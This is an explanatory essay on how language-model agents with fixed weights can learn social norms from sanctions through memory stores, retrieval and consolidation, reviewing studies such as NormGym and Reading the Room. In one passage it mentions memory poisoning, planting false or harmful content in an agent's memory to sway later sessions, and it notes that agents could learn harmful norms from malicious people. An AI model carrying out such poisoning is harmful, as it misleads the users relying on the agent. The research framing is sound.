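# Memory limits on norm learning in language-model agents with fixed weights

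## How an agent with fixed weights can learn a norm from a sanction

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do at each step, such as which file to open or what to write. The model's choices depend on its weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and on the text it is given at that moment. In many deployed agents the weights are fixed, so they do not change while the agent is in use. An event can affect such an agent's later behaviour only through text that a person or program saves and shows to the model again.

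People now put these agents into groups that have their own rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins a team's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, takes on tasks from anyone there and remembers relevant information from what it reads. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), since August 2026 the agent has also used its memory and standing instructions to decide when to speak up unasked, something offices have unwritten rules about.

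Suppose an assistant of this kind posts a project's weekly status report in a company-wide channel. A colleague answers, "Not here, please." The assistant apologises and finishes its other work. Its session (one continuous run of the agent) then ends, and the software clears its context. Forty sessions later, somebody asks it to post that week's report. Whether it picks the right channel depends on a long chain of events, most of which have nothing to do with the model's intelligence.

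### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a community's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, upheld by sanctions. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a test of norm learning on this definition and note that an agent can still do what a norm forbids. The chat software lets the assistant post the report in the company-wide channel, and the task counts as done. Only other people's reactions show that anything is wrong.

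A sanction is a social response that signals disapproval of an act. It can be as mild as not replying or as severe as a fine or removal from the group. Most sanctions are mild and carry little information, less than a remark like "Not here, please." Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people tend to sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove a post without explaining which rule it broke.

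Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote both papers, calls the skill that the assistant needs *normative competence*. Li and colleagues summarise it as the ability to detect a sanction, attribute it to the behaviour that produced it, and adjust later conduct accordingly. A person who detects and attributes a sanction usually remembers the lesson without trying, but an agent with fixed weights needs a separately engineered way to retain it.

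### Where the agent can keep a lesson

The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), that a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, distinct from the text the model was trained on. Windows have become very large. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Google's *Long context* reports that many Gemini models have windows of a million or more.

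The size of the context window limits how many past sessions an agent can keep in view. Suppose, for illustration, that each session takes 40,000 tokens. A million-token window then holds 25 sessions, and if the oldest text drops out first, the rebuke from session 1 is gone during session 26. Keeping all forty-one sessions in view would take 1.64 million tokens. A two-million-token window would be large enough for this example, but the assistant would outgrow it a couple of weeks later. Problems also start well before the window fills. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect called context rot.

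The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its memory. It has two main ways of coping. The first is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary, when the context grows too long. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that produces an encrypted item people are not meant to interpret, so a manager could not check whether it still contained the rule about channels.

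The other device is a memory store, which is text that the harness keeps outside the context window and preserves between sessions. Retrieval means choosing entries from the store and putting them into the context. Written lessons and external memory both date back to at least 2023. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) recounts that Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, stored verbal feedback and fed it into an agent's later attempts, and that MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, managed a hierarchy of memories for a model with limited context.

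The store can hold episodic records or general lessons drawn from them. An episodic record is a separate account of one occasion, such as that on Tuesday the assistant posted the report in the company channel and a colleague objected. Consolidation rewrites several such records into a shorter general lesson, such as "status reports go in the project's own channel". Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a commercial version of this process, which reads a memory store together with transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. It leaves the old store intact for comparison. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team among the things the process brings out. A shared preference that people have backed with a few rebukes is already close to a norm.

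A shorter lesson leaves things out. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists three things that consolidation can lose: details, the order of events, and conditions. Norms often have conditions, such as using the project's own channel except in the week of a launch. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that kept rewriting their lessons sometimes did worse than agents with no memory.

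### From the rebuke to the forty-first session

A little notation makes the chain easier to follow. It comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, who devised it to study memory poisoning, which means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory store so that it affects later sessions. It fits an honest lesson just as well. Let τ_t be the transcript of session t, with the user's request, the agent's actions, what it observed and its final response. Let M_t be the contents of the memory store after that session, starting from an empty store M_0. Then

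M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

where U stands for whatever the harness does when it updates the store: extracting facts, linking notes, merging or deleting them. When a new request x_t arrives, the harness retrieves

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

and puts the retrieved text c_t into the context with the request, before the model starts to reason. The function ρ may be a plain search for the entries closest in meaning to the request, or something more elaborate.

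The rebuke in session 1 can change the posting in session 41 only if the agent and its harness infer the lesson, write it down, preserve it, retrieve it and apply it.

*Inference.* The assistant has to work out from three words what the colleague objected to. It was most likely the channel, but the colleague may have objected to sharing the project, which might be confidential, to the length of the report, or to the assistant's habit of posting without asking anyone. If the assistant infers the wrong rule, the later steps can all work correctly and still not fix the problem. An assistant that concludes "keep reports short" will store that rule, retrieve it and follow it, but will continue to post in the wrong channel.

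The update M_1 = U(M_0, τ_1) has to write the lesson into memory. In some harnesses the model makes notes as it works; in others a separate model call reads the transcript afterwards and saves what seems worth keeping. Either way, the model can easily miss a three-word aside in a 40,000-token session about something else. If the harness compacted the session before making its notes, the aside may already be gone.

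*Preservation.* Between the rebuke and the new request, the harness applies U thirty-nine more times, producing M_2 through M_40. Each update could shorten the note, merge it with another or delete it as stale. Deletion is a risk because a rule that nobody has broken for a month can look unnecessary.

*Retrieval.* In session 41 the harness computes c_41 = ρ(M_40, x_41), and c_41 has to include the note. The rule about channels is a standing rule, one that stays in force but is not the task's goal, so the request may contain no word that points to it. "Post this week's report" will probably retrieve a note about status reports but may well miss one that reads "the company channel is for announcements". Retrieval also depends on where the harness files the note. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel, as well as workspace notes, which it saves from public channels and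 reads everywhere. A lesson filed only under the company channel, where the rebuke took place, might be out of reach when the next request comes from the project's channel.

*Application.* Once the note is in its context, the model still has to act on it, even if a report template names the company channel or the user is in a hurry.

These steps don't have to happen in the order listed. If a harness stores only the episodic record, the model doesn't infer the norm until session 41, when it reads the old exchange. The lesson is rewritten fewer times this way, but the harness has to store and find a longer record.

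Even if each stage usually succeeds, the whole chain can often fail. If each of the five stages succeeds in 90% of the cases that reach it (an invented figure, for illustration), the rebuke changes the posting in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. And 90% may be too high for preservation, because the note has to survive thirty-nine updates. To keep the note through all of them 90% of the time, a harness has to keep it 99.7% of the time at each update. At 99% per update, the note lasts until session 41 in only 68% of cases, and the whole chain works in about 44%, with the other four stages still at 90%.

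People repeat rebukes, and a second one whose chance of success was independent of the first would raise the 59% to about 83%. Repetition helps much less when the model misreads the same rebuke in the same way every time, or when the search for relevant notes always misses the same kind of note. These consistent failures seem at least as likely as random ones.

### The theory of appropriateness

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a sentence of disapproval should change a language model's behaviour, although the paper is about people. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, models a human being as an actor with something like a language model in the head. The actor has no built-in reward to maximise. It acts by continuing a pattern, which in effect means working out how somebody of its kind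 would normally behave in the circumstances and doing that.

An observation enters a temporary workspace of text, relevant memories join it, and a pattern-completion network p continues the text with an action. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If her memories are that she is hungry and likes apples, she will likely eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would make her even less likely to eat the apple, and would come up on many more occasions. If the banana were replaced with a plate, Alice would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is in the weights of p.

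In this scheme, a sanction is information with a social cause that reverses which of two acts is more likely. Before the rebuke, the agent is more likely to post in the company channel (a′) than in the project's channel (a), so p(a′) > p(a). Once the rebuke is in its context, p(a′) < p(a). Remembering a sanction also makes the act less likely, and seeing a colleague rebuked for the same act should have the same effect. Leibo and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a reward or punishment is a number that the learner tries to increase or reduce. Their sanction is text that conditions what the agent does next, so it can work on an agent with fixed weights, whose behaviour can now be changed only through text.

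Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit norms, which is less encouraging for agents with fixed weights. An explicit norm is one that people can put into words, like a law. When new, it is held in memory and affects behaviour only when the actor retrieves it and attends to it. An implicit norm, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, is hard to put into words and is stored in the weights. Explicit norms can become implicit through repetition. Leibo and colleagues compare this process with the way the brain is thought to replay the day's memories during sleep and gradually train the cortex on them, and they treat fine-tuning, the further training of a model on new material, as its counterpart. They too call the process consolidation, but it changes weights, whereas consolidation in a memory store only changes text. "Long-term memory" in their theory likewise means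 the weights, so a deployed agent's memory store belongs with explicit norms, however long it lasts.

The paper does not set out to say what to expect of an agent that can take in explicit norms but never make them implicit, so what follows is inference from it. Everything such an agent learns after release stays explicit. A person who has posted in the right channel for a year no longer needs to recall being told to, but the assistant needs its note as much for the four-hundredth report as for the second, and retrieval can fail each time.

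Norms that are difficult to put into words, such as how blunt one may be with a client, are a harder case because a one-line note can't capture them. The agent could store examples instead, and Leibo and colleagues hold that examples retrieved from memory can strongly influence behaviour with no change to the weights. So the loss is partial, but examples take up more room than a note, and the harness has to retrieve the right ones.

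Leibo and colleagues argue that when an implicit norm conflicts with an explicit one, the implicit norm tends to win, partly because people can reason their way out of explicit norms. Their example is a person who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor, reflects that much richer people give nothing, and concludes that there was no obligation. The assistant might similarly reason that its report is urgent, that the whole company would want to see it, and that the rule wasn't meant for a case like this. If training has left the model with a habit of sharing information widely, their argument suggests that this habit would tend to override a one-line note.

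The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment in which an agent learns a norm from a sanction. It supports its claim that implicit norms take precedence with findings in psychology and with other researchers' work suggesting that training a model's weights produces a behaviour more robustly than prompting does. It also assumes a more reliable memory than any real agent has. After each action the actor adds the full trace to its store, M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {m}, and nothing ever shortens or deletes an entry. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms, but the preservation stage cannot fail in a model with this memory. The conjecture would be much less secure if U replaced this simple addition.

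Engineers can make up for some of what is missing by having the harness load the most important rules into every session. This avoids the need for retrieval, as long as the list is short enough for the model to follow. Some researchers are trying to give agents something closer to the second mechanism. *RPMem* (2026), for example, describes a system that carries a learned numerical memory from session to session and updates it through a gate. Explicit norms do have the advantage of being easier to change. According to Leibo and colleagues, implicit norms change slowly and through repetition, regardless of the arguments. But if the company decides that reports belong in the general channel after all, someone can correct the agent's note. Anthropic lets administrators view, edit and delete what Claude Tag remembers.

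### Trained norms and local norms

A norm that a developer trains into a model before release is close to what Leibo and colleagues call implicit. It is stored in the weights, so nobody has to write it down, preserve it or look it up. Two common training methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers, and Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles. Wynn and colleagues object that such methods align a model with individuals, or some aggregate of them, and miss the dynamics of a group that enforces its own rules. Hadfield's *Alignment is social* (2025) had similarly argued that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient, and that AI systems should be able to adapt as a society's norms change.

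The objection is right about local norms, because no developer can train in the channel customs of every office, and those customs would have changed by the time the model came out. It is a weaker argument against training any norms into the model. An agent that learns its norms from interaction will learn them from whoever rebukes it, including people who are mistaken or malicious, and Leibo and colleagues note that real communities sustain some harmful norms. If the weights do override the notes, the agent will have trouble learning harmless local customs, but it will also have some protection against harmful ones. It seems sensible to use training for conduct that should hold everywhere and interaction for the rest.

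In practice, it is hard to tell whether an assistant learned a norm from a sanction or guessed it. If the assistant posts in the right channel in session 41, it may have learned from the rebuke, or it may have guessed, since plenty of the text models train on implies that a project's report belongs in the project's channel. Researchers therefore use arbitrary norms, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. An example would be an office rule that status reports go in the channel about the coffee machine. Some papers call these norms "silly rules". Both Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues use them. Such norms also exist outside experiments. Wynn and colleagues give the everyday examples of dress codes and greeting rituals, which groups enforce seriously although nobody's material welfare depends on them.

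The model's best aid to inference, general knowledge, also doesn't help with an arbitrary norm. "Not here, please" is enough for an ordinary norm because the model can infer the rest from what it already knows. For the coffee-machine channel norm, the same words rule out one place without indicating the right one. The assistant can find the right place only by watching where other people post and what happens to those who post in the wrong place.

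## A newcomer that remembers past debates but misses their rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues put an agent in much the same position as the assistant with the coffee-machine rule. The agent joins a group that follows an arbitrary norm. Nobody tells it what the norm is, but the members stop helping it whenever it breaks the norm. Because the agent keeps a record of earlier conversations, the experiment is a fairly direct test of whether remembering sanctions is enough to learn from them.

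### The community debate

The setting builds on multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over a few rounds. In Wynn and colleagues' version, two members know the norm and follow it, and they share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its last message complied with the norm. Otherwise they answer "No response." Both members run on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model, and the newcomer runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model.

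The newcomer works through 50 questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice problems. The newcomer gets more of them right when it can read the members' reasoning.

Of the 48 norms, 38 adapt instructions from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. These include using the ≈ sign, writing fewer than 30 words, and ending with "(end)". The other ten use invented words, so a message might have to begin with "gramblix" or use "velmish" in place of "a".

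The newcomer always takes part in the final round of a debate, but in earlier rounds it may only watch the members. The chance that it only watches falls from 100% in the first debate to zero by the last, with most of the drop coming early. The newcomer therefore has both the members' messages and the refusals it receives as evidence.

The newcomer learns very little from a refusal. Even if it had the list of 48 norms, thought them equally likely, and wrote a message that satisfied exactly one, a refusal would rule out only that one, which gives log₂(48/47), or about 0.03 bits of information. A proper answer would identify the norm and give log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 48. The real newcomer has no list, so, as with the coffee-machine rule, it has to get the idea from what the members do, and a refusal is mainly useful for checking a guess.

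### Ten debates of memory

The simplest agent in the study has only memory. After each debate, the harness adds a record to the newcomer's standing instructions, containing the question and what the newcomer sent and received in each round. It keeps only the last ten records. In the notation used for the assistant, U adds the new record and deletes the oldest, and ρ returns the whole store every time. Records stay unchanged until they are deleted, and the newcomer doesn't have to search for them. So if the agent still doesn't comply with the norm, it is probably failing to infer it or to apply it.

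The newcomer's accuracy on the questions stalled below 0.3, well short of its accuracy in a control condition where the members shared their reasoning whether or not the newcomer complied. A memory-only agent running on a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was still largely unable to follow the norms. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that an agent needs "some form of normative architecture".

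### Four normative modules

Wynn and colleagues built four normative modules, separate components that rewrite the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before the members see it. A module can run on a stronger model than the newcomer does.

*Direct edit* is the simplest. The module reads the newcomer's draft and transcripts of past debates, then edits the draft to match the transcripts' communication patterns without ever stating a rule.

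*Infer and edit* uses two calls to the model. In the first, the model reads the transcripts and states, in a sentence or two, the criteria that the members seem to follow. In the second, it edits the draft to meet those criteria. The prompt for the first call explains that some agents know the criteria and give unhelpful replies to anyone who doesn't meet them.

The *theory of mind* module reasons about what each member believes. It first compares the members' messages with the newcomer's and notes systematic differences. It then records a best guess at the norm and what remains uncertain. For each member, it estimates what that member takes the norm to be and rates how strongly the member is teaching or enforcing it. A further call checks the old hypothesis against all this and revises it. With two members, each update takes five calls before any editing.

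The *contrastive* module makes the most use of sanctions. It first classifies each reply to the newcomer as relevant to the question or not, which amounts to detecting refusals. It then compares debates among the members with debates in which they refused the newcomer, and looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference. After later debates, it tests the rule against the new evidence and corrects it.

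Direct edit did best, with an average norm-following rate of 61.4%. Infer and edit depended heavily on the underlying model, averaging 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. An error in the stated rule carries over into every edit based on it. The theory of mind module did especially well on symbols and emoji. The contrastive module learned some substitutions and turns of phrase very well but scored zero on many other norms. With Qwen3 8B, it followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79.2% of the time but never followed one requiring a star emoji. Its editing prompt asks for plain text without special characters, which may partly explain the zeros.

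The kind of norm mattered as much as the module. These are averages across modules and models, and some of the kinds overlap.

| Kind of norm | Example | Norm-following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small local addition | include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Invented word added or placed at a boundary | begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Minimum count | use "correct" at least twice | 41.8% |
| Control over the whole message | write exactly three paragraphs | 31.7% |
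| Invented word as a substitute | write "drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
| Exact count | use "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

Rates for single norms are less reliable than these averages. Wynn and colleagues report the rate for the check mark as 79.0% in one place and 54.5% in another. Rates can also differ widely between norms that look equivalent. Direct edit with Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm.

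Low rates on the harder norms don't necessarily mean that the module failed to learn them. A module may have learned that "drendal" replaces "and", and still break the norm by leaving a single "and" in a long answer. Exact counts have the same problem, and Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall at 68.5%, scored only 27.6% on them. The theory of mind module is also at a disadvantage on length norms because its prompts include an instruction to ignore differences in length, as Wynn and colleagues acknowledge. All three models are fairly small, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do with the same modules.

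### Habits copied along with the norm

In a real community, people do many things that nobody enforces. To model this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits drawn from the same catalogue as the norms. Members never refused anyone for lacking one of these habits. A competent newcomer should adopt the norm but not the habits.

The modules copied the habits as well as the norm. The pairings of module and model that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Wynn and colleagues call this over-imitation, a term from developmental psychology for children's copying of actions that serve no purpose. The two modules whose prompts direct them to enforcement, theory of mind and contrastive, over-imitated somewhat less.

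In one example of this mistake, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, while the members' habits included a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory of mind module produced a rule that every message must contain all four, with a made-up purpose for each. The lightning bolt was to mark paragraphs, the star was to mark secondary points in lists, and the two words were to tag sentences or paragraphs.

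If the newcomer follows this rule, its message contains a lightning bolt, so the members answer and the rule appears to work. The newcomer could learn that "velmish" is unnecessary by leaving the word out and still getting an answer, but it never omits the word while it follows the rule. It could also learn this from the members' messages, if one member omits "velmish" and the other keeps debating with that member. The module is poorly suited to detecting this, because it pools the members' messages without identifying who wrote each one.

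A rule that leaves out the norm is easier to correct than one that mixes the norm with unnecessary requirements. In another run, the norm was to include a star symbol, but the contrastive module inferred that messages must include "velmish". A newcomer that follows this rule and uses no star will get refusals, which give it a reason to reconsider the rule. Refusals can't reveal unnecessary requirements, so mixed rules are likely to last. They are also awkward to store, because if a harness later shortened the four-part rule to save space, nothing in the text would show that the lightning bolt was the part to keep.

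Copying everything may be reasonable for the newcomer. Adding an extra star takes almost no effort, a refusal means losing the members' help, and the newcomer can't be sure which features matter. Children seem to reason similarly. One explanation of their over-imitation is that they take an adult's odd, deliberate action to be a norm. But in a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, which Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying meant a material loss.

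So Wynn and colleagues made copying harder. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and the module about the cap. An agent that understood what the members were enforcing would drop these habits and still follow the norm. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B.

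This is better evidence of poor judgement than the habits that did little harm, but it is indirect. Wynn and colleagues infer from the fall in performance that copying continued, since the fall was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before. The harm was also a shortage of space, and no one showed disapproval, so the evidence doesn't show how these agents would respond if the members objected to the sonnets.

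### Why the memory-only agent fails

The memory-only agent might fail because its window is too short, because "No response." carries too little information, or because it is never told to look for a norm. The ablations, which change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, don't separate these explanations because none of them varies the window length, the wording of the refusal or the newcomer's instructions. One changes how quickly the newcomer moves from watching to taking part, and the main patterns stay the same. Another changes the number of debate rounds, and accuracy hardly rises after three. The last adds parts to the theory of mind module. The answer therefore has to come from comparing the agents and from other studies.

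A short window is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the modules also use a window of ten debates. Some of them carry a written hypothesis from one debate to the next, but direct edit, the module that did best, doesn't. Ten debates must therefore contain enough evidence to learn many of the norms.

The contents of the ten places may matter more. The memory-only agent's record contains what it sent and received. By the later debates it is taking part in nearly every round, so if it keeps breaking the norm, its record will be mostly its own failed messages and refusals, and the compliant messages it saw early on will have dropped out. A longer window would keep them. Fifty debates would fit easily in a million-token window, since three speakers over three rounds per debate would produce about 90,000 words in total at 200 words per message.

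Filling the context with failed messages could do harm. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls that had just failed. Showing a model its failed call along with the error message made it more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, so most of it came from the call's exact wording. The memory-only record has the same form, a verbatim message followed by a rejection. If norms work like tool calls, this record makes the newcomer more likely to keep writing in its old way, while direct edit's transcripts make it more likely to write as the members do. This is a guess, because Gumaan didn't study norms. The effect was also weaker in the larger model within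 each family, and Claude Sonnet is presumably much larger than any of the models tested. Leaving the newcomer's own messages out of the record would be a simple way to test this.

The uninformative sanction is certainly an obstacle. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models correct their work after different kinds of feedback. On tasks that required specialised knowledge, models told only that they had failed fixed 34.4% of the requirements they had missed, slightly fewer than models that tried again from scratch (36.5%). Models given critiques by a model that could see the marking criteria fixed 73.8%. A bare failure notice did help Claude Sonnet 4.6 with programming, where it could work out why its code had failed. The study tested task requirements rather than norms, but an arbitrary norm seems closer to the tasks that required specialised knowledge, because a model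 can't discover it by reasoning alone.

But the modules received the same sanction and did much better. The prompt for direct edit, the most successful module, doesn't mention refusals, so its success may be due almost entirely to imitation. That would also help explain why the modules had such trouble telling norms from habits.

The newcomer may not recognise "No response." as a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper from Leibo's group, conjectures that newcomers adopt existing norms, but explicitly assumes that they can recognise sanctions. Models do seem to miss the subtler ones. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with unstated norms and recorded whether they backed down after a sanction, for example by apologising or changing their tone. The models backed down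 after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. Backing down is easier than learning the norm, so these figures are a generous upper limit on how often the models learned it.

The remaining possible explanation is the instructions. The newcomer's prompt tells it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the other agents are unwilling to engage, but doesn't suggest that the group might have a rule. The prompts for the theory of mind and contrastive modules state that there is a hidden norm and describe what it might look like, including required tokens, symbols and formatting. Infer and edit gets no such description, and it sometimes looked for the wrong kind of norm. When the norm was to include the phrase "As an AI language model", it listed the phrase, but only after a general requirement for clear, structured and precise reasoning.

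The difference in prompts also complicates the theory of mind ablation. With Qwen3 8B on six norms, compliance was 20.0% with the module and 2.1% with infer and edit. The gap could come from reasoning about the members' beliefs or from the instruction to watch for small tokens and emoticons. More elaborate reasoning made little difference. Compliance was 21.1% when the module also estimated what the members thought of the newcomer, 20.9% when it stated its confidence, and 20.5% when it did both. These differences are much smaller than the standard error of about 15 points, and each condition had only one run per norm.

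*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested something close to the missing condition. It gave eight models group-chat transcripts in which the participants followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and asked for the next message. Adding a hint that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm raised average compliance from 33.2% to 46.1%. Most of the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5, which rose from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. The test has only 38 scenarios, and the norms came from demonstrations, with no sanctions. Even so, some models could evidently find the norm in the transcript but often didn't follow it without the hint.

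The lack of any prompt to look for a norm therefore seems the most likely main cause of the memory-only agent's failure, at least for a capable model, and the contents of its record seem to make the failure worse. Wynn and colleagues are right that their memory-only agent doesn't learn the norms, but their further claim that an agent needs a normative architecture is premature until someone tests the same agent with the same ten debates and one added sentence telling it to look for a norm. Direct edit already does little more than this, since it is a single instruction to match the transcripts, carried out in a separate call. Such a hint may still be far from enough. In NormGym, Li and colleagues ask the agent to state its belief about the norm at every step, and the best model finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes.

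## Learning hidden norms from visible sanctions in NormGym

NormGym removes two of the difficulties that the newcomer faced in the debates. Li and colleagues tell their agent to work out which norm the group follows, and a red cross marks every violation by anyone as soon as it happens. They also test much stronger models.

### Fifty norms in a café

The world is a grid of cells laid out as a café. The newcomer shares it with five to nine other agents and has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving by a door. At each step it moves one cell or waits. The norm never physically prevents a move. For each norm n, let w_n be 1 if a move is permissible and 0 if it is not. The public sanction is then ω = 1 − w_n, and the newcomer's reward for the step is

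R = R_task − 20ω

where R_task includes 10 points for each goal reached. One violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals.

The 50 norms fall into four families. Twelve *access* norms restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Eleven *procedure* norms govern how or when an agent moves, for example by requiring a wait after every two moves. Sixteen *coordination* norms prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase. Eleven *allocation* norms divide seats, doors and space among agents, sometimes by group. One such rule assigns different doors to agents in orange, green and blue shirts.

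Scripts control the other agents. During learning, one of them ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe both violations and compliance. After 200 steps, the newcomer takes six tests for each norm, three in the café and three in a new layout such as a library. Li and colleagues set up every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Their main measure, joint success, requires the newcomer to reach both goals without a violation.

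### What the newcomer remembers

At each step the model receives a picture of the grid, a list of everyone's positions, and a memory with three parts:

- the last ten steps, each with the newcomer's position, the other agents' positions, the newcomer's action and reasoning, and whether it received a sanction;
- up to five older steps for which the newcomer received a sanction;
- its current belief about the norm, in words, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

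The paper's main text describes the list of older steps as a record of observed violations, but the prompts in its appendix show that the list includes only the newcomer's own violations. A sanction on another agent appears as a red cross in the picture for one step and is not kept in memory unless the model mentions it in its reasoning or its belief.

The model can rewrite its belief after every action, so it has up to 200 chances to improve or distort the text. When learning ends, only the last belief and its confidence go into the tests. The newcomer starts each test with an empty record of steps and can't revise the belief. The harness copies the belief word for word into every prompt, so preservation and retrieval can't fail between learning and testing, and any failure has to come from inferring the norm, writing it down or applying it.

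### Inferring a norm and following it

These are the joint success rates in the café, in per cent. The human column is explained below.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | Best human per norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
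| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Four small open-weight models stayed below 5%. Opus 5 fell only to 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 40.7% in the new layouts, so what these two models had learned mostly carried over.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56.0% of the tests when it had to infer the norm and 9.3% when the researchers stated it. Stating the norm thus removed about five-sixths of the failures, which suggests that the model had much more trouble inferring norms than applying them. The difference was largest for queues, where its pass rate rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. It also reached more of its goals, 99.7% compared with 86.3%, so a wrong belief about the norm seems to interfere with ordinary errands too. Only GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with the norm supplied, but Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals without being given the norm, so the errands themselves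 can't be what held it back.

Each norm has only one learning run, and every test of that norm uses the belief it produced. The 150 café tests therefore give roughly as much information as 50 independent ones, which would put the standard error on Opus 5's score at about 7 points. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the norm is far too large to be due to chance.

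The human figure of 88.0% is the best performance anyone achieved on each norm, averaged over 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people tried each norm. If each person had an independent 41% chance of succeeding, the best of four would succeed on 88% of norms. The average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues included people mainly to check that the tasks were solvable, and the figure is good evidence that they were.

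### Learning from one's own sanctions

Li and colleagues tracked learning by having GPT-5.6 Sol score every stated belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores. For the stronger models, the average score rose quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off well below the maximum, while the agents kept violating the norms and receiving sanctions.

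Li and colleagues suspect that agents settle too early on an incomplete belief. The average alone doesn't establish this, because agents that learned the easy norms in 50 steps and never learned the hard ones would produce the same curve. One run provides stronger evidence. By step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a distance of six from a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the belief. The model revised it only at step 96, when it received a sanction itself.

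On average, beliefs also improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. An office assistant that learned this way would have to make most mistakes itself before it stopped making them. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own violations.

Some of this asymmetry may come from the harness. When the newcomer is sanctioned, the prompt says so in words, the ten-step record includes it, and the list of older violations can keep it for much longer. When another agent is sanctioned, the model has to spot a small mark in a single picture. The comparison also puts compliant behaviour at a disadvantage, because it happens all the time and any learning from it is averaged over many steps. Even an agent that climbed the whole scale from 1 to 7 by watching compliant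 moves would gain only 0.03 points per step over 200 steps. Neither point accounts for the 173 moves, but together they make the general finding less certain than it looks.

An agent that learns only from its own sanctions also leaves some errors uncorrected. Sanctions, like the refusals in the debates, can't show that a rule is imaginary. For example, an agent that keeps its distance from other groups never finds out that this is unnecessary unless it pays attention to agents that mix with them.

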